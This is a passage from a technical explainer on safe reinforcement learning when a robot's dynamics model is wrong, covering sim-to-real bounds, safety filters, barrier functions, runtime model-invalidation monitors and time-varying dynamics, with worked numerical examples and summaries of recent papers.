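With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and C = 1, the bound is 9.9. A policy with an expected cost of 5 in the simulator could therefore cost up to 14.9 in reality and exceed a budget of 10. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε and C, the bound is only 0.09. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter, appears twice because the model can be wrong at each of those steps and each error can affect costs for about that many steps afterward.

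The bound is almost exact for some environments. Suppose a robot never crashes in the simulator, but in reality crashes with probability 0.001 at each step and then incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. Its expected cost is 0 in the simulator and 9.0 in reality. If the robot instead bumps into something, incurs a cost of 1 for that step only and carries on, the expected cost is only 0.099, a hundredth of the bound.

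The bound is also loose if the model is wrong mainly in places the policy rarely visits. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a version in which ε is an average over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, and adds a term for differences in the starting state.

### The risk over a whole run

For the probability of a violation, imagine running the assumed and the true system side by side. At each step, the random draws can be matched so that both systems move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The two runs are therefore identical for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, and identical runs are either both safe or both unsafe. The probability of a violation thus changes by at most

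1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

For ε = 0.001, this limit is 0.095 over 100 steps and 0.63 over 1,000. The robot that crashes with probability 0.001 per step reaches it exactly. To guarantee that the change stays below 1% over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001 or less. By the earlier formula for estimating transition probabilities from data, a designer whose environment has 100 states and four actions would need about 390 billion observations of each state-action pair to be 95% confident of that accuracy.

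Total variation measures how easily an observer could tell two models apart, which may have little to do with danger. Suppose the wind on the leaning object follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the designer believes that b is 0.5 when it is 0.4. A push of 0.2 then moves the object 0.02 less than expected, which gives ε ≈ 0.16. Over ten such steps, the bound allows the violation probability to change by up to 82 percentage points. But the controller u = −0.8x brings the lean back towards zero for either value of b, and an object that starts near zero would almost never leave the interval.

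Without wind, the problem is worse, because two models that predict 0.580 and 0.581 have a total-variation distance of 1. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, avoid this by using the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far the predictions are apart. They prove that the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus

γL/(1 − γ) × (average Wasserstein distance).

L limits how much the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.99, L = 10 and an average distance of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.99. But L is a property of the real system, and As and colleagues acknowledge that it can only be estimated from real data. It can also be very large where a small displacement determines whether a robot recovers or falls.

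### A weaker motor than the designer assumed

These bounds ignore how the controller responds to errors. The leaning object, without wind, shows why that matters. Suppose a safety filter assumes that b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and replaces a learner's push only when necessary, with the smallest push that keeps the object inside [−1, 1] for every b in that range. At x = 0.9, this push must satisfy

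1.08 + 0.4u ≤ 1, hence u ≤ −0.2.

If b is really 0.3, a push of −0.2 moves the object to 1.02, which violates the constraint. A full push would have moved it to 0.78, so the motor was strong enough, but the filter used too little of its strength.

Suppose the learner keeps pushing outwards, so the filter has to act at every step. Outside the interval, the filter uses the smallest push that would bring the object back to 1 if b were 0.4, up to a maximum push of 1. With b = 0.3, the lean then follows x⁺ = 0.3x + 0.75 and settles at 1.07, so it stays slightly outside the interval. The table shows what happens from x = 0.9 for other values of b.

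| True b | Lean after the filter's push of −0.2 | Later, with the filter acting at every step | Lean after one full push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | Settles at 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | Settles at 1.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | Settles at 1.14 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | Grows without limit | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | Grows without limit | 0.98, then 1.08 |

As b falls from 0.4, the final violation grows smoothly until b reaches about 0.233, where the lean settles at 1.17. Below that value, the filter's small early pushes let the object lean so far that even full pushes can't bring it back. For b = 0.2, a full push at 0.9 would have prevented this. For b = 0.1, no controller can keep the object inside the interval starting from 0.9, because the true invariant set is only [−0.5, 0.5].

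A margin helps with moderate errors. If the filter aims for 0.9 instead of 1, it pushes with −0.45 at x = 0.9. With b = 0.3 the object moves to 0.945 and later settles at 0.96, so the error in b no longer causes a violation. However, the margin also keeps the learner out of states near the edge when the model is right. The same margin is too small for b = 0.2, and for b = 0.1 the designer would have to confine the object to half of the interval from the start.

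Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the most permissive safety filter available. This does not reduce safety if the filter is perfect. With an imperfect model, however, such a filter leaves the least room for error, because it intervenes as late and as little as possible.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) tested ATACOM, a method that uses a known dynamics model to turn a learned action into one that respects the constraints, in simulated air hockey. The experiments gave ATACOM values for the robot's maximum velocity that ranged from 50% to 150% of the true value. Agents that overestimated the limit generally had more constraint violations than those that underestimated it, because they issued commands the robot couldn't follow. With the correct value, the violation rate was 0.1%, which the paper attributes mainly to the low control frequency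 of 50 commands a second and to errors in tracking the commands.

### Violations in proportion to the error

Control theorists have a condition under which small disturbances cause only small violations, called input-to-state safety. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, begin with a system for which this isn't true:

ẋ = −x + x²u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of x, and the state is safe if x ≤ 2. With u = 0, the state always moves back towards zero, so doing nothing is safe. But if a disturbance of 1 is added to the input, the rate at x = 2 is −2 + 4 = 2, and x grows without limit. With the controller u = −x², the rate at x = 2 under the same disturbance is −14. Under this controller, a disturbance of size d can never push x beyond 2 + d²/4, which is 2.25 for d = 1.

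The general argument uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A controller is safe if h never falls faster than αh, for some positive number α, because the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge. Let q be the effect of one unit of input on the rate of change of h. A disturbance of size d can lower that rate by |q|·d. To compensate, the controller has to exceed the usual condition by q²/ε, where ε is now a positive number that the designer chooses:

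ḣ ≥ −αh + q²/ε − |q|·d

The sum of the last two terms has a minimum of −εd²/4, reached when |q| = εd/2. So if h starts above −εd²/(4α), it can never fall below that level. The controller keeps the system inside a set slightly larger than the designer wanted, and how much larger depends on the disturbance. The designer needs d only to work out how far the system might stray, not to build the controller.

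*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with α = 1 and a disturbance that oscillates between −3 and 3. The uncorrected controller repeatedly let the system leave the safe set. With ε = 1, h can fall to −2.25, and with ε = 0.1 only to −0.225. The smaller ε kept the simulated system inside the original safe set but pushed it far from the edge, which hurt performance. In the tunable version, the enlargement is still εd²/(4α), but ε varies with h, so the correction can be strong near the edge and weak elsewhere.

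In this framework, a wrong b acts as a disturbance to the input. If the designer assumes 0.4 and the truth is 0.3, then 0.3u = 0.4(u − u/4), so the disturbance is a quarter of the push. However, the theorem of Alan and colleagues assumes that the controller can push as hard as it needs to. In their example, the correction is an extra push of 1/ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.1, and the leaning object's motor can't exceed 1. Because of this limit, the violations in the table stop being proportional to the error once b falls below 0.233. Kolathaya and Ames note that the result is less interesting for large disturbances, because the enlarged set extends far into the unsafe region.

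### Errors in the form of the equation

A wrong value of b is a parametric error, meaning the equation has the right form but a wrong number in it. A structural error is a mistake in the form of the equation, such as a missing delay, state variable, or contact between objects. The designer may have computed a large margin for b and none for structural errors.

Suppose b is exactly 0.5, in the middle of the assumed range, but each push takes effect one step late:

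x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.5 × (previous push)

The object is at 0.9, and there was no push in the previous step. The filter commands a push of −0.2, but the push takes effect one step late, so the object moves to 1.08. The filter then commands −0.74, but only the earlier −0.2 acts, and the object reaches 1.20. Over the next two steps it returns to 1.07 and then 0.78. Calculating b separately from each of these four steps would give 0, 0.14, 0.37 and 0.72. Widening the range of b doesn't correct the model, because no fixed b describes this system.

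Input-to-state safety can treat the delay as a disturbance equal to the previous push minus the current one. But this difference can be as large as 2, twice the strongest push, so the bound is of little use. Kolathaya and Ames report that sensing and actuation delays had caused collisions between flying robots whose barrier functions were supposed to keep them apart.

For one kind of structural error, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, derive a limit on the damage. They train a quadrotor's policy on a simplified model in which the drone takes on any commanded tilt instantly. In the full model, a second controller has to turn the drone, so the actual tilt lags behind the command. They assume that a tilt error changes the distribution of the next position and velocity by at most L per unit of error,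 and add up these changes over the run. If the policy is safe with probability 1 − δ in the simplified model, it is safe in the full model with probability at least

1 − δ − L·(e₀ + βD)/(1 − κ).

Here e₀ is the initial tilt error, κ is the fraction of the error that persists from one step to the next, D is the total change in the commanded tilt, and β is how much of each change becomes error. For example, with δ = 0.025, e₀ = 0, κ = β = 0.5, L = 0.1 and D = 1, the guaranteed probability falls from 97.5% to 87.5%. If the drone keeps manoeuvring, D grows, and the guarantee weakens until it is worthless.

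In simulation, Rabiei and colleagues varied how fast the second controller responded and how well it damped oscillations. They tested each setting from 100 starting points, with the goal on the very edge of the safe region. Violations occurred only with slow, poorly damped controllers (a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second and a damping ratio of at most 0.6). The other settings had none, although 100 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Their published equations for the drone contain no noise. Without noise, any tilt error gives a total-variation distance of 1, so the assumption about L fails. The experiment therefore supports the general trend but doesn't test the formula.

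A method can stay safe despite a structural error in its model. In another air-hockey experiment, in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the controller's model omitted damping and noise that the simulator included. The method stayed safe because it learned its estimate of long-term safety from data collected in the simulator. A policy deployed without further training has no such chance to learn about the error beforehand.

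### Violations measured after leaving the simulator

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) reported no known earlier work on how a wrong model affects an agent's ability to satisfy constraints when deployed. Researchers have since tried several remedies. *Dynamics Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies underestimated costs as a central problem. Its method relabels the simulator's rewards and costs to match the real environment more closely, and makes the cost estimates more cautious where they are uncertain. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues) and *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia et al., 2025) instead train the agent to be robust to a range of dynamics.

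The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many randomly altered versions of the simulator. SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, adds a penalty to the cost wherever the altered simulators disagree about the next state. This penalty stands in for the Wasserstein term in their bound. They trained policies with each approach only in simulation, then compared them on real hardware, using five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. On both machines, the policy trained with plain domain randomisation satisfied the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin in reality, while the SPiDR policy satisfied it in both settings. The race car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because the policy trained with plain domain randomisation often overshot the target.

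As and colleagues also trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another, on six tasks with five repetitions each. Policies trained on a single nominal model violated the constraint in all six tasks, as did policies trained with domain randomisation, while SPiDR met it in all six. The race-car task involved a structural error, because the training simulator left out some of the phenomena in the test simulator, and SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit.

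This last result is better than the theory can explain. The versions of a simulator, like the members of a neural ensemble, can all share the same error, and the penalty may then be small in dangerous situations. As and colleagues prove safety only for a suitable penalty weight and a bounded mismatch, and they describe the disagreement as an effective measure of that mismatch especially when the real system is close to the simulated ones. The penalty may have helped simply because the real SPiDR car drove more slowly, which left more room for errors of every kind.

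The size of a violation matters as well as whether one occurs. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports how far a simulated drone intruded into obstacles. Over 100 flights, the deepest intrusion per flight averaged 0.1 millimetres in the training simulator and 18.8 millimetres in a more detailed one, where the worst was 97.1 millimetres. Velocity-tracking performance differed by only 13.2% between the two. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training by a margin that matches the intrusions. That would cover the errors the second simulator revealed, but not those it shares with the first. The real drone flew a tenth of the test cases without an intrusion. If that means ten flights, the result is compatible with an intrusion rate of up to 26%.

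A policy can still perform well on a new system but no longer be safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, gives the example of a robot that still places objects accurately but exceeds its force limits.

### Testing a policy without running it

Tangri and Calliess check each new policy on real data before deploying it, rather than bounding the simulator's error. Their method, Dejavu, requires a current policy that already operates safely in the real environment. It uses recordings of that policy to score a candidate trained in the simulator. If the current policy brakes half the time in some situation and the candidate would brake 60% of the time, a recorded step with braking gets a weight of 1.2 and a step without it gets a weight of 0.8. Dejavu multiplies these weights along each run and averages the weighted costs over many runs to estimate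 the candidate's real cost. It deploys the candidate only if an upper confidence limit on this cost is within the budget.

The test is valid even when the simulator is wrong, but the simulator's errors affect how much data the test needs. Suppose the real cost limit is 25, the candidate met a limit of 10 in the simulator, and the simulation lemma bounds the simulator's error at 9.9. The candidate's real cost is then at least 5.1 below the limit, ignoring a small correction for the finite length of recordings. When the recordings are noisy, a gap half as large requires about four times as many runs. With a worse simulator, fewer candidates have a large enough gap to pass.

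The experiments used three simulated tasks, each with 20 repetitions and a deliberately optimistic training simulator. In one task, a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and in another, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazard zones. Dejavu met its guarantee of at least a 90% probability that no policy it deployed would exceed the safety limit. CPO, a standard algorithm that learned directly in the test environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit. SPiDR stayed safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, and Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty for each environment. An older method that also tests candidate policies before deployment was safe but barely improved on its starting policy.

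Dejavu replaces the assumption of an accurate simulator with several others. The initial policy must be safe, which Dejavu can verify from that policy's own runs. The candidate must also stay close to the current policy, because fifty steps with an importance weight of 1.2 each multiply to about 9,100, and a few such runs would dominate the average. Dejavu caps these weights, but if a run exceeds the cap, the estimated cost can be too low, which could let an unsafe policy pass. The recordings must also come from independent runs under dynamics that stay fixed, so they become outdated if the road turns icy after the test.

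## Can a system notice during deployment that its model is wrong?

A system can often notice that its model is wrong, because a monitor can compare each observed transition (a state, an action and the state that followed) with what the assumed dynamics allow. Model invalidation means using such data to show that the assumed dynamics or uncertainty set is wrong.

Suppose the designer of the leaning object believes that b lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but it is really 0.3, and there is no wind. At x = 0.5, the agent pushes with −0.5. If b were in the assumed range, the next state would be between 0.30 and 0.40, but the object moves to 0.45. No b in that range could produce this result, so a single step shows that the range is wrong while the object is still far from the edge.

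Wind weakens the test. If gusts can move the object by up to 0.05 either way, the model allows anything from 0.25 to 0.45, and the same push exposes the error only if the wind blows outwards. A full push of −1 exposes it regardless of the wind, while a push of −0.2 does so only if the outward gust is stronger than 0.03.

### Monitors derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives runtime checks of a model from its safety proof, since checks written by hand might leave out an assumption that the proof relies on. The method starts with a model of both the control software and the physics, and a formal proof that the model is safe. A theorem prover then turns the statement "some run of the model leads from the previous state to this one" into simple arithmetic that a computer can check at every step.

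Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. The controller chooses a flow f at least every ε seconds. If the level is x and the maximum is m, the verified model allows only flows up to (m − x)/ε. For example, if m is 10 litres, x is 9.5 litres and ε is one second, the limit is 0.5 litres per second. The monitor makes two checks.

- Does the controller's choice fit the model? If an unverified controller asks for 0.8, the choice fails, and a fallback action replaces it before the valve moves.
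- Does the measured result fit the model? If the controller asks for 0.4, the level should be at most 9.9 a second later. A reading of 9.95 means that water is coming from somewhere the model omits.

The safety proof covers any run that passes both checks. After a failed check, the proof no longer applies and the fallback takes over. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee that the fallback is safe only if there is a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Without such a limit, they write, safety guarantees are impossible, and the fallback is a best effort.

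A monitor can catch a bad control decision before the valve moves, but it can detect a physical deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, point out that software can undo a wrong step, whereas a car cannot go back in time. A monitor that checks whether a car is at least one foot from other cars may raise the alarm too late to prevent a crash. Their monitors therefore check a stricter condition taken from the proof, such as whether the car still has enough distance to stop.

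### Ruling out every explanation

The 2018 paper also deals with inaccurate sensors. The monitor then has to check whether at least one true state, close enough to the measurements, could explain them, while the controller's actions must be safe for every true state that the measurements allow.

Suppose a model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and a sensor measures that speed with an error of at most 0.1. Two measurements can then differ by up to 0.2 without contradicting the model. If the readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74, each consecutive pair passes this check, even though the speed must have risen, because the first and last readings differ by 0.24. Mitsch and Platzer show that checking only consecutive pairs allows a total drift of up to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps, where Δ is the sensor's largest error. For ten steps and Δ = 0.1, that is 2.2.

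The monitor tracks which true values fit all the measurements so far. The first reading allows speeds from 0.40 to 0.60, the second narrows this to 0.48–0.60, and the third to 0.56–0.60. The fourth requires at least 0.64, so no constant speed fits all four readings and the monitor raises an alarm.

This is a set-membership test. The monitor keeps the set of models or values consistent with the data and raises an alarm when the set is empty. Ahmadi and colleagues also discard dynamics that are inconsistent with the data in order to learn safely, but they assume the true dynamics are in the initial set, so the set can never become empty.

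For the leaning object, each transition gives a range of possible values for b, and the monitor keeps the overlap of these ranges. Without wind, one transition might require b = 0.42 and the next b = 0.58. Both values are in the assumed range, but no fixed b explains both transitions. A safety proof still applies if it allows b to take any value between 0.4 and 0.6 at each step. But if the agent had concluded from the first transition that b is exactly 0.42, no valid proof would cover its later actions.

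### Several models, each with its own proof

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses evidence that a model is wrong to choose between models as well as to raise alarms. The agent starts with several candidate models of the environment, each with its own monitors and a controller proven safe under that model.

1. It removes every candidate that cannot explain the last transition.
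2. It finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.
3. It lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm choose one of these actions.

Suppose b is either 0.25 or 1 for the leaning object, there is no wind and x = 0.9. Pushes from −1 to −0.32 are safe for both values of b. A push of −0.32 moves the object to 1.00 if b is 0.25 and to 0.76 if b is 1, so one step shows which value is correct. If b is 1, the agent can then use pushes as gentle as −0.08.

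The safety theorem assumes that one of the candidates is accurate. The accurate model never contradicts an observation, so the algorithm never removes it. The algorithm takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates, so its actions are safe under the accurate one. A more active version of the algorithm sometimes requires actions that would tell the candidates apart. If such a safe action exists in every state for every wrong candidate, the probability that a wrong candidate remains tends to zero.

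Designers create the candidate models before deployment by changing an existing model. Changing the equations usually breaks the safety proof, so Fulton and Platzer provide "verification-preserving model updates", which change the equations, the control rules and the proof together. One update replaces an unknown quantity, such as a car's maximum braking, with a measured value everywhere it occurs. Others add a disturbance to the equations, or make a stationary obstacle move in a circle and tighten the controller's distance rule to match. Another learns linear equations from recorded data and produces a controller and a proof for them.

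Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method that used one model. The experiment supports the theorem, but the candidates included the correct factor, so it did not test what happens when every candidate is wrong.

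If no candidate is right, the theorem does not apply. A wrong candidate may match every transition seen so far, in which case the agent continues to rely on it. Otherwise, the data eventually rule out every candidate. With b = 0.2 in the example, the push of −0.32 moves the object to 1.016, which neither candidate predicted. The published algorithm then allows every action, because "safe under all remaining candidates" is trivially true when there are none. A designer therefore has to add a rule that triggers the fallback when no candidates remain.

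### Betting against the model

The tests described so far require bounded noise. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution, no transition is impossible, so a monitor has to detect when unlikely transitions have become too frequent. Standard statistical tests are designed to be run once on a fixed set of data. If a monitor repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every step, the chance of at least one false alarm over a long run is far higher than 5%.

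Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to monitor a barrier certificate for a random system. A barrier certificate is a nonnegative function B that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a run that starts in state x₀ becomes unsafe with probability at most B(x₀). The last condition depends on the dynamics, so it can fail when a certificate learned in a simulator is used on the real system.

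The null hypothesis, which the monitor tries to refute, is that B does not rise on average. The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each step that B will rise. If B changes by δ, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λδ,

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the step. With λ = 5, a rise of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.1 and a fall of 0.02 by 0.9. Under the null hypothesis, the gambler cannot expect to make money, whatever the betting strategy. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that the money *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20, and it can check after every step without raising the rate.

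The betting strategy affects only how fast the money grows when the certificate is wrong. Cao and colleagues bet more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling. The monitor needs only the value of B at each step, not a model of the dynamics.

They first tested the monitor on two systems with valid certificates, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. For each system, they ran 1,000 simulations from each of 1,000 starting states. The highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 0.9% in one system and zero in the other. In two systems with invalid certificates, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states. With a simpler monitor, which only compares B with its starting value, the alarm rate exceeded 5% for 18% of the starting states in one system and 24% in the other.

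Cao and colleagues invalidated one of the certificates by adding a disturbance to the system. Alarms then occurred in 47% of runs, but no run left the safe set. An alarm therefore means that the evidence contradicts the proof, but not necessarily that the system is in danger.

They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the commanded direction by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. The table shows how often the arm left its permitted workspace in 180 faulty runs. The three alarm thresholds differ in how much evidence they require early in a run, and the false-alarm limits follow from the paper's theorem.

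| Setting | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| Strict early threshold | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant threshold | 10% | 22.2% |
| Low early threshold | 27% | 10.6% |

With the low early threshold, the monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. In one faulty run, the alarm came at step 154, and without it the arm would have left the workspace at step 206. In the runs that the monitor missed, the arm often left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping also didn't help the robot complete its task, which it did in 5.6% of the faulty runs with the monitor and 6.7% without it.

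### How long does detection take?

Cao and colleagues leave the theory of detection delay to future work, but a simple case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the model says that a bad event occurs in 1% of steps, and it really occurs in 5%. The best possible bet uses the ratio of the two probabilities. Each bad event multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each normal step multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. The logarithm of the evidence therefore grows on average by

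0.05·ln 5 + 0.95·ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

per step. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the evidence has to reach 100, whose logarithm is 4.6. This takes about 4.6/0.041 ≈ 112 steps, during which we expect five or six bad events.

This is the delay for an ideal test, which is given the true rate of 5%. A real monitor also has to estimate the rate, so it takes longer. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. The ideal test needs about 1,180 steps and 24 bad events if the true rate is 2%, but only about 11 steps and two bad events if it is 20%.

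The false-alarm rate applies to each run, so a fleet of robots that makes 1,000 runs could have ten false alarms even if the model is right. To keep the chance of *any* false alarm in 1,000 runs below 1%, the designer can allow each run a false-alarm rate of only 0.001%. The evidence must then reach 100,000, and the ideal test takes about 279 steps instead of 112, during which 14 bad events occur.

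If the bad event is a crash, all these delays are too long, so the monitor should track a harmless earlier sign, such as errors in predicting the next state. For the leaning object, suppose the wind follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the designer believes b is 0.5 when it is 0.3. With pushes of 0.5, an ideal test at the 1% level needs about three steps to find the error. With pushes of 0.1 it needs about 58, and with no pushes it never finds it. An agent that pushes less out of caution therefore takes longer to discover that its model is wrong.

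### More caution when predictions fail

A system can keep running after an alarm. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets a learning algorithm fly a small quadrotor near the ground. The method treats everything the model omits as a disturbance that depends on the state, and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance's range in each state from data. It then computes the set of states from which the quadrotor can avoid the ground even if the worst disturbance in that range acts at every moment. The learning algorithm can take any action inside this safe set, and a safety controller takes over at its edge.

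The safety guarantee holds only if the true disturbance lies within the range assumed in the model. Fisac and colleagues note that a wide range leaves the learner little freedom, while a narrow one may exclude the true disturbance. Their method starts with a cautious range, narrows it where new measurements justify this, and keeps checking whether it still fits the data. If the measurements make the range implausible, the safe controller takes over earlier, even in states that are safe according to the model.

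Monitoring can give the controller time to respond if the true disturbance at the current state is inside the predicted range with some margin, and neither the disturbance nor the range can change abruptly from state to state. The range then keeps containing the true disturbance for at least the margin divided by (L × the maximum speed), where L is the sum of the maximum rates at which the disturbance and the range can change per metre. With a margin of 0.2, L = 1 and a maximum speed of 2 metres per second, the controller has at least 0.1 seconds to start moving back to where the model has been reliable.

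In the experiment, the quadrotor learned to follow a vertical path without crashing. The researchers then switched on a fan that the model did not account for. With the validation, the quadrotor backed away from the disturbed region. Without it, the quadrotor hit the ground, even though it had the same robust safety controller.

### Repairing a policy after an alarm

The data that trigger an alarm can also help correct the error. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) applies this idea to neural-network policies with learned certificates, in systems without randomness. One monitor flags any observed state where the system is unsafe or the certificate's conditions fail. Another estimates how much time is left before that happens and warns if it is too short. The flagged states become training data for a new policy and certificate, and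 the process repeats until monitoring finds no more violations.

The process can end with an incorrect certificate, because the monitor checks only the states it has observed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing correctness with unknown dynamics requires further assumptions. Their loop also has to run the system many times, including in states where the policy fails, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on most real machines.

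Cao and colleagues retrained their systems too. In the robot-arm tests, the share of faulty runs that left the workspace fell from 46.1% to 0.6%, and the share that completed the task rose from 6.7% to 56.1%. These tests used the same starting positions and faults as before, so they are weak evidence about other faults. In another system, whose certificate had been invalid from the start, retraining reduced the unsafe runs from 42.9% to 0.04%, and the monitor stopped raising alarms. About 400 of the million runs still left the safe set, all without an alarm. A certificate that allows a small probability of failure can be correct even when some runs fail, and the monitor tests only the certificate.

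### When an alarm can't help

A model can fit all the data a system has collected and still be wrong about states or actions the system has not tried. If the model describes the leaning object's motor correctly only for weak pushes, the system cannot detect the error until its first strong push, which may come in an emergency.

An alarm also has to come while a safe response still exists under the real dynamics. When b was really 0.2, the safety filter assumed it was at least 0.4 and allowed a first push from x = 0.9 that left the object leaning too far to recover. A monitor would have detected the error right after that push, which was one step too late.

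The backup controller may also depend on the model that the data have just shown to be wrong. The robot arm could stop safely because locked brakes hold it in place, whatever has gone wrong with its commands. The quadrotor could retreat because the model was still accurate away from the fan. An aircraft whose controls respond in the wrong direction can't stop in midair or retreat to a place where its model is accurate.

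A designer can improve the odds by testing the model early, in states with room for error. If the object starts at 0.3 and the agent pushes with −0.5, the assumed range of b predicts a next state between 0.06 and 0.16. If b is actually 0.2, the object moves to 0.26, which reveals the error while the controller can still hold the object easily. But this test push is safe only if b is below about 2.7, so the designer needs to know an upper limit on b before running it.

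## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics change over time?

An environment's dynamics can change, as when motors wear out, tyres lose grip or traffic gets denser at rush hour. Most of the methods described so far assume that the dynamics stay the same, and therefore that old data are as useful as new data. When the dynamics do change, a designer can still prove a safety guarantee by assuming a limit on how fast or how much they change. Without such a limit, the available guarantees cover only totals or averages over a long run.

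### An interval that shrinks around the wrong value

Suppose the motor of the leaning object is wearing out, so b starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.0001 each step. The wind has a standard deviation of 0.05 and every push has a strength of 0.5, so each step gives an estimate of b with a standard error of 0.1. The agent averages all its estimates and uses an interval of two standard errors on either side of the average.

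After 100 steps, b is 0.49 and the average is about 0.495, so the interval of ±0.02 usually contains b. After about 250 steps, the interval excludes b more often than not. After 2,000 steps, b is 0.3, but the average is still about 0.4 and the interval has narrowed to ±0.0045. A filter that relies on this interval pushes too weakly and lets the object leave the safe interval, as did the earlier filter that assumed b was at least 0.4.

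Confidence bands from Gaussian processes have the same flaw. The formula for σ contains the points where the agent took measurements but not the readings, so σ shrinks even when new readings contradict old ones. Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, prove a corrected bound for dynamics that change between episodes. With high probability, the prediction error is at most

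βσ + ξ·D,

where D is the total change in the dynamics since the oldest data in use, measured in the RKHS norm. The factor ξ grows with the amount of data. For ten episodes, a noise level of 0.1 and an information gain of 10, the formula gives ξ ≈ 2,000. A total change of only 0.001 then adds 2 to the band on each side, which makes it useless for an object that has to stay between −1 and 1. The bound explains why an agent should discard old data, but it is far too loose to serve as a safety margin in this example.

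### How much data should the agent keep?

The simplest remedy is a sliding window, in which the agent averages only its last W estimates of b. If b changes by at most r per step and each estimate has a standard error of σ, the typical error is about

rW + σ/√W.

The first term is the change in b over the window, and the second is the noise that remains after averaging. With σ = 0.1 and r = 0.0001, the sum is smallest at W ≈ 63, where it is about 0.019. It rises to 0.033 with a window of 10 steps because of the noise, and to 0.103 with 1,000 steps because of the drift. Running the system for longer doesn't reduce the error below 0.019, whereas with a fixed b the error would shrink towards zero.

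For a 95% interval, the designer can double the noise term, which makes the best window 100 steps and the interval ±0.03. This interval is valid only if r is correct. If b really falls by 0.001 per step, the average over 100 steps lags behind b by about 0.05, and the interval contains b less than 3% of the time. Past data can show how fast b has been changing, but they can't rule out that a drive belt will snap at the next step.

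Iten and colleagues analyse two ways of forgetting, a sliding window and a periodic reset that deletes all data every H episodes. They measure performance by dynamic regret, the total reward lost compared with using the best policy for each episode's dynamics. Leaving out factors that depend on the kernel, their bound over N episodes is

N/√H + H^(3/2)·P,

where P is the total change in the dynamics. As with the window, a larger H reduces one term and increases the other. If P stays small as N grows, a suitable H makes the average loss per episode shrink towards zero. If the motor wears steadily, P grows in proportion to N, and no choice of H achieves this.

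In another test of the reset method, a real remote-controlled car had to park by sliding into place. Its maximum throttle was gradually lowered from the 14th episode. By the 30th episode, the car that regularly deleted its data still parked successfully, while the one that kept all its data did not. This is evidence about adaptation, not safety, because neither the theorem nor the experiment included a safety constraint.

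### CMDPs with a limit on total change

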